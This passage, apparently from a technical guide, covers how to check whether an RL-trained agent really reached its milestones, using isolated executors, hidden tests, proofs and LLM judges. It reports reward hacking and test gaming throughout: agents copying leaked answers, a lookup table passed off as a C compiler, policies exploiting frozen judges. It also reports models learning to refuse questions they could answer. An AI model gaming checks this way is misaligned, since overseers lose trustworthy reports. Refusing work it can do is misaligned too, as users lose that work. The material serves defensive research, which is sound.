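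Under the usual form of GRPO, a milestone can teach the agent only if it changes the difference in total reward between attempts. An agent that writes a separate list of milestones for each attempt can exploit that difference, so the gate has to prevent this. How well the gate blocks trivial milestones depends on how accurately it assesses their relevance.

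## Checking completion by running code

After the gate admits a milestone, the system still has to determine whether the agent reached it. If the milestone comes with a check, an executor (a program that runs other programs) can run the check and report the result, so the verdict doesn't depend on how the agent describes its own work.

### From milestone to verdict

Suppose the migration agent claims the milestone "users can log in against the new database". A careful executor would take five steps:

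1. Copy the agent's whole environment, including its files, database and installed software.
2. Start the copy somewhere the agent can't reach.
3. Fetch the tests from storage that the agent can neither read nor write.
4. Run them and compare the results with the expected ones, using a program that the designer fixed before training.
5. Return only a pass or a fail, and delete the copy.

Running the check on a copy prevents the agent from changing what is being checked and keeps the check from disturbing the agent's work. Step 4 is harder to secure, because testing the migrated service means running code that the agent wrote. If that code runs on the same machine as the test program, it may be able to alter the results. It is safer to send login requests from a second machine and judge the service only by its replies. Step 5 matters because a detailed error message can reveal the expected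 answer.

Answers can also leak by accident. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes tests of contract-review agents whose workspace still held cached outputs from earlier evaluations. These files contained the expected answers, and agents with file access copied them. They scored 47 out of 47, while the same set-up scored 68.1% in a clean workspace. The clean workspace also gave the agents no tools, so the leak may not explain the whole drop, and all the figures come from single runs. But the leak itself is clear, because one of the 47 expected answers wrongly treated a full stop as a serious contract violation, and the agents gave that answer too.

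Wahi removed the files and the access to them, which is more reliable than telling agents not to look. He also began planting impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. A designer can do the same for milestones but should leave the impossible test out of the reward, because otherwise no honest agent could complete the milestone.

### What a pass establishes

A check is sound if everything it passes is correct, and complete if it passes everything that is correct. Tests are rarely sound. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that should recognise prime numbers. If the only test is whether it returns "true" for 3, a program that returns "true" only for 3 will pass.

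| Check | What a pass establishes | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible unit tests | The code works on cases the agent could see | Cheap, but the agent can write code for those cases alone |
| Hidden tests | The code works on cases the agent couldn't see | Someone has to write them and keep them secret |
| Environment-state check | A fact about the environment is true, such as a service answering on a certain port | Cheap, but the fact may be true for the wrong reason |
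| Formal verification | The code meets a mathematical specification for every permitted input | Someone has to write the specification, and the code needs a proof |

A designer can also check whether the tests catch faults. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) describes a method in which models insert assertions at intermediate points in a program, which is close to writing milestones with checks attached. A good assertion passes on the correct program and fails on mutants, which are copies with a fault added on purpose. The assertion "true is true" is useless because it also passes on every mutant. For the migration, the designer could add faults to the old service's login code, which is known to work, and see whether the login tests fail.

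### When the policy writes the tests

Running a test separates the verifier from the policy only if the policy can't write or edit the test. Even then, the test itself may be mistaken, and running it won't correct the mistake.

In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write both programs and their tests. Their system, Sol-Ver, asks the model for several solutions to each problem, along with test inputs and their expected outputs. If at least one solution passes all the tests, the system treats that solution and the tests as correct. The model trains first on these matching pairs, then on comparisons between them and the answers that didn't match. Lin and colleagues repeated this three times and measured the results on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems.

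| Measure | MBPP, before and after | LiveCodeBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the benchmark's own tests | 38.6% → 41.0% | 18.2% → 27.2% |
| Test outputs predicted correctly | 42.7% → 51.8% | 20.1% → 41.5% |
| Flawed programs that the model's tests accepted | 12.8% → 9.6% | 20.8% → 18.6% |

Agreement between code and tests therefore contains some useful information, even when one model writes both. But on LiveCodeBench the trained model's tests still accepted nearly one flawed program in five, and that rate barely improved while the other two measures rose sharply. (The paper's headline improvement of 17.49% in test generation matches the average relative fall in this false-positive rate, although the conference abstract calls it accuracy.)

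One of the paper's examples shows how code and tests can share a mistake. The problem asks for the number of whole minutes in a given number of seconds. After the first round, the model's tests gave the answers as 3 minutes for 3,781 seconds and 5 minutes for 3,901 seconds, when the right answers are 63 and 65. Both wrong answers count the minutes past the hour instead of the total. A program with the same misreading would pass these tests, and Sol-Ver would then train the model on both the program and the tests. The third round's tests had the right values, so the method can correct such errors, but it isn't guaranteed to.

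An agent that sets its own milestones should at least have to submit its check before starting work. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that tests written after faulty code detect significantly fewer faults than tests written independently, because they tend to repeat the code's mistakes. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98% of the tests that models generated from buggy code failed on the bug and passed on the corrected version. Submitting the check first prevents the agent from copying a fault from finished code into the check, though a misunderstanding of the task could still affect both the check and the work.

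### Proofs instead of tests

Formal verification removes the problem of untested cases. Wilf and colleagues used Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. A Verus specification states which inputs are allowed and what must be true of the output. A proposer writes specifications, and a solver writes a program for each, along with the annotations Verus needs to prove it correct. The solver makes ten attempts per specification and trains only on those that pass. The share that pass measures how hard the specification was, and the proposer uses these results as examples in its prompt. The proposer's weights don't change, and it earns no reward.

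With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method's success rate on a verified version of MBPP was 36.8%, compared with 3.8% for similar training without newly proposed problems. The paper's claim of a 9.6-fold improvement is based on these figures. The comparison is flattering because the baseline did worse than AlphaVerus, an earlier system that uses only prompting and reached 6.5%. The method and the baseline were also both trained on the benchmark's specifications, though not on human solutions. When training started from a different set of problems, the method reached 25.3% and the baseline 11.0%, which is still a large difference.

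In an ablation, an experiment that removes one component, Wilf and colleagues trained the solver on all its attempts, whether or not they passed verification. The score fell from 25.3% to 11.3%, about the same as training without new problems. The proposed problems therefore barely helped on this benchmark unless something checked the solutions. Removing the difficulty labels had a much smaller effect, lowering the score to 23.0%. The ablation compares checking by proof only with not checking, so it can't show how much better proofs are than ordinary tests.

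Proof checking is also poorly suited to GRPO. Verus is sound with respect to the specification but not complete, so it rejects some correct programs whose proofs are missing or too difficult for it. Wilf and colleagues chose a method that leaves rejected attempts out of training, whereas GRPO can penalise them, which could train the policy away from correct work.

#### The wrong specification

A proof shows that code meets its specification, but someone still has to make sure that the specification describes what they want. Wilf and colleagues' example specifies a program that finds the largest number in a non-empty list. It has two conditions on the output:

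- every number in the list is less than or equal to the output;
- at least one number in the list equals the output.

If the second condition were missing, a program could ignore the list and always return the largest number that the format can store. If the first were missing, it could return the first number in the list. Verus would correctly accept both programs, since each would meet its specification.

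*VerusEval* (2026) lists two further faults that verification can't catch: a specification may exclude valid inputs, or it may be vacuous, meaning it demands nothing. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found in a benchmark of 1,403 C programs that, when the code was wrong, models sometimes wrote a specification that was too weak or that followed the code's mistakes. The wrong code then passed verification, and more advanced prompts didn't fully solve the problem. Sol-Ver has the same weakness, except that here the shared mistake is in the specification.

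Odd specifications do little harm in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, because a solver can learn to program from an odd exercise, but a milestone with an odd specification rewards the wrong work. Checking specifications by hand takes time, and *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) identifies the effort of writing them as a fundamental limit on the use of formal verification. For the migration, proofs might be practical for a small, critical part, such as the code that decides whether a login session has expired. Tests would have to cover most of the rest.

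### Visible and hidden tests on long tasks

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far visible tests can mislead. Their benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel, with reference solutions of about 1,500 to 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests then check whether the features work together. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and the reference solution passes both sets. The measure is

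Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

where each *s* is the share of tests passed.

Almost all the agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores also grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. However, length is only a rough predictor, with an R² of 0.21.

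In the most blatant case, an agent asked to write a C compiler instead produced a table of the correct outputs for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version had the best visible score, so it discarded the compiler. A training reward based on visible tests would also favor the table over the compiler.

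Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", but they acknowledge that this database wasn't a deliberate hack. The gap can also come from a lack of skill, since combining features is harder than building them one by one. Omissions in the tests used during development can cause a gap too. An AI agent under human supervision had built a C compiler using a separate test suite that checked only valid programs. On SpecBench's tests, the compiler had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs.

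Making more of the tests visible had mixed results. When the visible tests included combinations of features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues conclude that extra tests help when the agent has the ability but lacks the signal.

#### One milestone with two sets of tests

The migration agent's login milestone can use the same design, with the old service as a convenient source of hidden tests. Before training, the designer can record how the old service responds to sequences of requests, such as resetting a password and then trying the old one, and keep the recordings from the agent. The new service should respond the same way.

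Suppose there are 10 visible tests of single features and 20 hidden tests of such sequences. Four attempts produce these invented results:

| Attempt | What the agent did | Visible | Hidden | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | moved accounts and sessions properly, with one bug | 9 of 10 | 17 of 20 | 0.05 |
| B | wrote separate code for each feature | 10 of 10 | 8 of 20 | 0.60 |
| C | stored the replies that the visible tests expect | 10 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 1.00 |
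| D | stopped early | 3 of 10 | 5 of 20 | 0.05 |

If the milestone gives a reward of 0.1 for passing every visible test, B and C receive 0.1 and A and D receive nothing. Under GRPO, the advantage is about +1 for B and C and −1 for A and D, so training makes the stored replies more likely and the nearly finished migration less likely.

If the milestone instead pays 0.1 times the hidden score, the rewards are 0.085, 0.040, 0 and 0.025, and the advantages are about +1.54, +0.08, −1.21 and −0.40. A correctly ranks first and C last.

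The gap would make a poor reward. A small gap shows only that the visible score is close to the hidden one, so A and D have the same Δ although D did very little. With 20 hidden tests, a single test changes the hidden score by 0.05, so small differences in Δ mean nothing. A large gap is a reason to inspect the attempt, and only inspection can distinguish B's poor design from C's deception.

Once the hidden score determines the reward, it is no longer an independent measurement. The designer then needs a third set of tests that never affects training, especially because fixed checks tend to become less reliable as a policy trains against them.

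### Agents that stop too soon

Tests of the final environment also show how well agents judge when they have finished. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, gave 17 models 46 long tasks to complete by typing commands, with a time limit of about 90 minutes for most runs. The benchmark's designers divided each task into subtasks, which work like milestones that the agent didn't write. After the agent stops, a fixed program checks files, outputs and running services and gives each subtask a score *r* between 0 and 1. The total is a weighted average:

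R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

For the data-processing and engineering tasks, the agents could see a few simple checks that carried little weight, while hidden checks on harder inputs decided most of the score. The fixed program runs inside the agent's own container, so this design is less isolated than one that tests a copy.

Only 50 of the 782 runs scored 0.95 or higher, which Li and colleagues count as success. Another 90 ended between 0.75 and 0.95. An agent rewarded for milestones it set itself could earn most of its intermediate reward in runs like these 90 without finishing the task.

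Most of the unsuccessful runs ended because time ran out, but in 124 the agent stopped on its own. Li and colleagues call 14 of these "false finishes" because the score was at least 0.75 and the agent stopped with work still to do. They conclude that agents systematically overestimate how complete their work is. The evidence for that is fairly thin, since seven of the 14 came from different models on the same task, which had an unusual hidden requirement that all seven may have missed. Many of the other early stops came at low scores, and some of those agents may have given up. The 124 runs do show that an agent's decision to stop is poor evidence of completion. An executor doesn't rely on that decision, so its result is the same whether the agent stopped out of confidence or gave up.

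## Judging completion with a frozen or held-out model

Programs can't fully check some milestones. Suppose the migration agent proposes "the guide explains how to undo the migration if it fails". A program can confirm that the guide has a section with a matching title, but it can't check whether the instructions are complete. A training run produces thousands of guides, which is impractical for people to review, so designers usually use a language model as the judge.

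A frozen judge supplies the training reward, and its weights stay fixed while the policy trains. A held-out judge evaluates the policy without contributing to the reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), for example, compares several ways of running the training judge, then grades the resulting policies with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model not used in training.

### What freezing does and doesn't prevent

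If one network acts as both policy and judge, an update that changes how it writes guides can also change how it grades them. Freezing the judge rules this out. But the policy still learns which guides the judge accepts, and an incomplete guide that the judge accepts gets the same reward as a complete one. Because the judge never changes, it will keep rewarding guides with the same omission.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen models on school-level maths problems with frozen judges that were given each solution but not the correct answer. In one pairing, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained against a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge. The judge's acceptance rate on new problems rose from 65% to 93%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 61% to 44%. When Wang rewarded the same policy for matching the correct answer instead, its accuracy rose by about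 five points, so the training method did not cause the drop.

Most of the wrong solutions that were accepted looked like ordinary solutions. A larger judge accepted one that was right at every step except the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

How much harm a judge's errors do depends on whether the policy can learn to trigger them. Suppose first that the errors are random. The judge accepts a share α of unfinished milestones and rejects a share β of finished ones, regardless of how the agent did or described the work. If an accepted milestone pays 1, an unfinished one earns α on average and a finished one earns 1 − β. Finishing therefore adds

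J = (1 − β) − α = 1 − α − β

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, J is 0.7. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant α, so the policy still learns to finish milestones, but more slowly. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the scale again. If J is zero, the policy stops learning to finish milestones, and if J is negative, it learns not to finish them.

Suppose judge A accepts 10% of incomplete migration guides at random, while judge B accepts only those that end with a confident list of tested steps, which 2% do at first. Judge B would look better in a test before training because its false-positive rate is five times lower. But with a reward of 0.1 per milestone, the agent receives an average of 0.01 from judge A for an incomplete guide, however it writes the guide. It receives the full 0.1 from judge B once the policy has learned to add the list every time.

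Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, found this difference across a survey of 58 studies. In one, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark even though the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, a checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained a particular word, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. But random errors can also do harm, as when a Llama model collapsed after 30% of questions had reversed rewards, and they do more harm when training time is short.

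A policy can exploit even errors that follow no pattern if it sees the same tasks repeatedly. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) built a grader that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After the policy was trained, the grader accepted 83 to 85% of its wrong answers to the training questions, because the policy had memorised which wrong answers would be accepted. On new questions, the rate was still about 35%. Fresh tasks therefore limit the damage from patternless errors, but they won't help with the confident list, which works on any task.

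### Predicting which error the policy will exploit

Exploitable errors are dangerous only if the policy finds them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict before training which one a policy would exploit first. For each flawed pattern, they calculated its exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of responses per training step. The propensity *p* is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and FPR is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of times per step that the judge rewards the pattern.

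Lyu and colleagues studied 14 known answer patterns that contain no real mathematical work but that some judges accept as correct. Their policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so they seeded them into the examples used to fine-tune the policy before reinforcement learning. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

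They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges. Each run lasted 300 steps of 256 responses, and three of the runs were unseeded controls. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of all test answers that fit the pattern, were wrong, and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs, all seeded.

| Predictor | Runs (of 12) in which it ranked the first exploited pattern highest | AUROC, exploited against unexploited patterns |
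|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The AUROC figures come from the 24 runs with the four main judges. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

For someone choosing a judge, the most important result is that accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit the judge. One judge classified 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, and another 93.3%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the less accurate judge in only one, because the more accurate judge accepted several of the empty patterns far more often.

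The seeded answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and no exploitation occurred without them. The experiment therefore shows which error a policy exploits first once it produces several, but not how often exploitation arises naturally. A follow-up used a more realistic share of seeded answers, with only two patterns making up 3 to 3.8% of the examples. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

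Blocking a single pattern achieved little. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the first exploited pattern, the policy exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later.

#### Why hard tasks are riskier

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight tries. It never occurred on problems that the policy solved five to seven times. GRPO's formula helps to explain this. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group, the mean reward is *q*, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), and each accepted response has the advantage

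(1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q)

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems, which gave each accepted response an advantage of about 2. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, and the advantage was 0.75.

A pattern must also score above the average response. One that the judge accepts 60% of the time scores far above average on the hard problems but slightly below average on the easy ones. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause of this gap. Still, designers add milestones mainly to hard tasks, where false completions would have the largest advantage.

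#### Auditing a judge before training

To audit a milestone judge, a designer would sample attempts from the starting policy, sort the false completions into kinds, and measure how often the judge accepts each kind. With 256 responses per step, a kind that appears in 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of

256 × 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 3.1

If it appears in only 0.3% of responses, the exposure is about 0.5. The lowest exposure that led to exploitation in the 36 main runs was 1.92, so the audit would flag the first case but not the second.

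That threshold comes from one small policy, one set of training settings and runs of 300 steps. It wasn't exact even under those conditions, since one run with a top exposure of 2.74 showed no exploitation. It also applies only to the first pattern exploited. In three of the six follow-up runs, the other seeded pattern took over later, although its exposure before training had been only 0.89 to 1.46.

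Longer runs are likely to reach patterns with lower exposure. In the curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the time of first exploitation, halving the exposure roughly doubles the wait. The curve puts first exploitation at about step 90 for an exposure of 3.1 and at about step 625 for 0.5. The second figure is extrapolated far beyond the end of their runs, but it suggests that exploitation of the rarer pattern may only be delayed.

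Sampling takes the most compute. Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 responses from each starting policy for each set of problems. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 responses, its propensity is below about 0.075% with 95% confidence, which keeps its exposure under 0.2. A designer who can run only 300 long migration attempts can rule out only propensities above about 1%. A pattern that never appeared in those attempts could still have an exposure of 2.6 if the judge always accepted it.

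The audit also covers only errors that the designer can recognise and count. The wrong sum in Wang's experiment has no recognisable feature to count, so the designer also needs a way to notice exploitation during training.

### Measuring with a held-out judge

Testing the policy on new tasks isn't enough if the judge used in training also grades them. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that rewards rose on both training and held-out questions, and takes this as evidence that the gains weren't confined to the training questions. But one judge graded both sets, so an error it makes everywhere would raise both scores. The paper acknowledges that it has no comparison with human graders or a second judge.

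*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge that awarded the reward with a held-out judge throughout training. Qwen3 models were trained to answer medical and scientific questions, and GPT-4o mini rewarded their answers using a checklist of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, both graded the Qwen3 models' answers to a separate set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much per token, so it graded only these periodic tests.

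For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the training judge's score and the held-out judge's score both rose at first. Around step 240, the held-out score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On scientific questions, the held-out score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues check whether the training judge's score rises while the held-out judge's score falls, and they ignore the size of the gap. A training judge that always scores 20 points too high creates a large gap even if the policy isn't exploiting it. A constant bias can't make the two scores move in opposite directions, but a held-out judge whose errors change with the policy's style could do so without any exploitation.

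They therefore also counted overclaimed criteria, which the training judge marks as met and the held-out judge rejects. At step 600, these made up 41.5% of all criteria on the medical questions. The opposite disagreement accounted for only 2.5%, so almost all of the training judge's errors favoured the policy.

A held-out judge can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training against reasoning models produced a policy whose answers misled the held-out judge too. People should therefore read a sample of the completions where both judges agree, as well as those where they differ.

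#### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues reduced the exploitation by removing a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step, so a trick that satisfied only one criterion was rewarded only on some steps. All attempts at the same question were scored on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise GRPO would compare scores from different checklists.

With about half of the criteria dropped, the held-out score late in training was 30.1% instead of 28.2% on medical questions and 57.4% instead of 50.4% on scientific ones. Peak scores hardly changed, so the method mainly slowed the decline. On scientific questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Dropping about 60% of them gave slightly worse results than dropping none, presumably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. Most of these figures come from single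 runs.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria test the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping such pairs together raised the held-out score by a further 0.8 points on medical questions and 1.5 on scientific ones.

For the migration agent, the designer could reward a random half of the admitted milestones at each step. All attempts in a group would need to share one milestone list, so that the same milestones could be dropped for each. Random selection would reduce the expected reward from exploiting the judge on any one milestone, but it wouldn't help if the same trick worked on all of them.

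### Calibrating the judge against people

Before training, a designer can compare the judge's verdicts with human ones, but a small comparison can mislead. Wahi tuned a judge that rates code quality from 1 to 5. Its scores exactly matched the human scores for 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but for only 51.9% of the full suite of 54. If the full suite includes the tuning directories, agreement on the other 39 was only about 41%.

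Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the rest, so some disagreements may come from errors in the labels. An exact match on a five-point scale is also a stricter test than agreement on pass or fail. A designer should still keep some human-labelled milestones out of tuning and report agreement on those.

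Rewording the judge's instructions four times left agreement at or below the original 46.3%. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%, a gain of only three directories over the original instructions.

Agreement on ordinary work also doesn't show how a judge behaves once something optimises against it. In another of Wahi's tests, a program that rewrote an agent's instructions found which terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for the agent's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

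#### Strict judges

Designers may respond to false positives by making the judge stricter, but a judge that rejects good work can teach a model not to attempt work it can do. Yue and Vance trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", which earned half the reward of an accepted answer. One strict judge accepted only answers it rated as almost certainly correct. The training questions covered 12 capitals of former states that the model knew, and the judge rejected 11 of its answers. On questions it had not trained on, the model then declined to name 98% of the former states' capitals it had known before training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of them right.

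To test the cause, they built a grader that was about as lenient overall as the answer key and changed only its verdicts on those 12 answers. The model refused 5% of the new capitals when the grader accepted all 12 and 90% when the grader rejected them all. This effect barely showed in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate.

An agent that writes its own milestones could avoid a whole kind of work. For example, if the judge often rejects good instructions for undoing a migration, the agent earns more reward by never proposing them. The designer should therefore measure false rejections separately for each kind of milestone and track which kinds the agent stops proposing.

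### Choosing and replacing the judge

Both size and model family affect how far a policy can exploit a judge. In Wang's experiments, a policy with 0.5 billion parameters started at 33% accuracy and trained against these judges, among others:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
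| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Larger Qwen judges were more robust, but the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters differed widely. The Qwen judge was the most robust of the three, even though the policy was also a Qwen model. Using a judge from a different family therefore doesn't guarantee more robustness, although it may reduce the errors the judge and policy share. Accuracy did not improve under the best judge, but even rewarding this small policy for correct answers brought no clear gain.

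A larger judge can also be easier to fool than a smaller one of a different type. Lyu and colleagues tested a general model with 35 billion parameters that accepted one of the empty patterns on 85% of problems. A specialised verifier with 0.5 billion parameters accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. Designers should test their actual judge, with its actual prompt, on false completions.

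The evidence the judge sees may matter as much as the model. When Yue and Vance showed the judge the correct answers, the trained models no longer refused the questions about capitals. For the migration guide, the designer could give the judge a list of everything an operator must restore. But such a reference doesn't make a judge safe, since all seven judges in Lyu and colleagues' study had one.

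The judge should also see records of what the agent did. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that each rewrote a slow database query and made it faster. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results, while the other never checked its query against the real database. A judge that saw only the new queries and their speed could easily miss this difference.

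Kwok and colleagues also improved their judge by repeating each evaluation. Its accuracy at picking the successful attempt from a pair rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.4% with 16. Repetition averages out random errors, but it doesn't correct systematic ones, such as consistently accepting a certain kind of false completion.

The software around the judge needs a rule for verdicts it can't read. Wahi's early system replaced them with a middle score of 3. When a rewrite deleted the judge's scoring instructions, these default scores happened to be closer to the human average, and the system promoted the broken version. *Rubric-Grounded RL* gives no reward for an unreadable verdict, which is the safer rule for milestones.

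The designer should consider replacing the judge when the held-out score falls over several evaluations while the training score rises, or when the judge accepts more and more false completions. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of error on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. On long runs, it makes sense to measure them in between as well.

Replacing the judge doesn't undo what the policy has learned. If a false completion that once appeared in 2% of attempts now appears in half of them, any new judge will have to grade it 25 times as often as it would have at the start. The designer should also return to a version of the policy from before the scores diverged. If the held-out judge is then used for training, the designer needs another one for measurement, as with hidden tests.

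## Training a verifier against the policy

A frozen verifier keeps rewarding the same mistake until someone replaces it. Designers can instead retrain the verifier during the run on the mistakes the policy has found. This requires evidence from outside both models of which acceptances were mistakes, and the published methods differ mainly in where they get it.

### One round of the loop

Take the milestone "the guide explains how to undo the migration if it fails" again. A reliable check exists, but it is slow: an engineer follows the guide on a copy of the migrated service and sees whether the old service comes back. One round of training then has four steps:

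1. The policy writes guides and earns reward when the verifier accepts them. Some of the accepted guides are incomplete.
2. Engineers test a sample of accepted and rejected guides and label each one as working or not.
3. The verifier trains on the labelled guides.
4. The policy trains against the new verifier, and the next round begins.

Let V(y) be the verifier's estimate of the probability that guide *y* works. Let c(y) be the trusted label, which is 1 if the guide works and 0 if it doesn't. Training the policy maximises

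J_policy = E[V(y)]

and training the verifier minimises

L_verifier = −E[c(y) log V(y) + (1 − c(y)) log(1 − V(y))]

where E is an average over guides. The trusted label appears only in the second formula. The policy earns as much for a broken guide with V = 0.9 as for a working one. But the broken guide adds 2.30 to the verifier's loss and the working one adds only 0.11, so one confident mistake outweighs about twenty correct verdicts.

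A designer without labels might train the verifier on its own verdicts, setting c = 1 whenever V is above 0.5. A verifier that gives V = 1 to every guide then has zero loss, and the policy gets the maximum reward. The same is true of a verifier that gives V = 1 to guides with a heading called "Rollback" and V = 0 to all others, once the policy always writes that heading. Both standards are wrong, but abandoning them can't lower the verifier's loss or raise the policy's reward.

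Labels also become less productive as the verifier improves. If 2% of accepted guides are broken, testing 200 of them finds about four mistakes. A designer can find more by training an adversary to maximise

J_adversary = E[(1 − c(y)) V(y)]

which pays only for broken guides that the verifier accepts. The adversary needs trusted labels too, because without them it can't tell a successful attack from good work.

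The idea comes from prover-verifier games, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021. A prover tries to convince a verifier of an answer, whether or not the answer is right, and the verifier learns to decide correctly. Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models in 2024, using the known answers to school-level maths problems as labels. They rewarded the prover in one role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a second, "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it.

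### Known answers as labels

*RL Tango* (2025) also trains both models on maths problems with known answers. The policy writes a solution in *K* steps. The verifier marks each step as correct or incorrect, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The policy earns 1 if its final answer matches the known one. It also earns 1/K for each step marked correct and loses 1/K for each step marked incorrect. The method computes the advantages for the two rewards separately and then blends them:

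A = (1 − α) A_answer + α A_steps

With GRPO, α starts at 0.1 and falls towards 0.001, partly to limit reward hacking late in training. The verifier receives a reward of 1 when its overall verdict agrees with the known answer, plus up to 0.8 for following the format. Both objectives therefore use the known answer, and nobody has to label the steps.

After 200 updates, a policy with 7 billion parameters averaged 46.1% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO using only the known answers. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 10% to 20%, or three more of the contest's 30 problems.

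Those results don't show how much of the benefit comes from updating the verifier and how much from having step rewards at all. Only a small experiment separates the two, using 1.5-billion-parameter models that join the last letters of a list of words. With a frozen verifier, the policy made no progress for 20 updates and finished below a policy trained with no verifier. Updating both models gave the best accuracy.

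A frozen model of that size is a weak baseline, though, and a designer could choose a stronger one. On ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find errors in maths solutions, the trained 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 43.9, against 32.6 for the standard instruction-tuned model of the same size. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 49.3 with prompting alone.

The design is attractive for milestones because a verifier could also learn from a migration's final check alone. However, early in training, when most solutions were wrong, *RL Tango*'s verifier soon learned to answer "incorrect" every time. To counter this, *RL Tango* weights each solution by the inverse square root of the number of solutions in its class, right or wrong. With 10 right solutions and 90 wrong ones, each right solution counts three times as much as a wrong one, so the right solutions make up a quarter of the total weight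 instead of a tenth. If every migration fails, there are no right solutions to weight, so the verifier would also need some labelled milestones.

### A second model as the label

Many tasks have no known answer. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second model's score in place of a trusted label. They work with reward models, which score answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. Their adversary attacks one reward model, R₁, with another, R₂, as the reference:

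R_adv(y) = R₁(y) − λR₂(y) if R₁(y) > T, and R₁(y) − C otherwise

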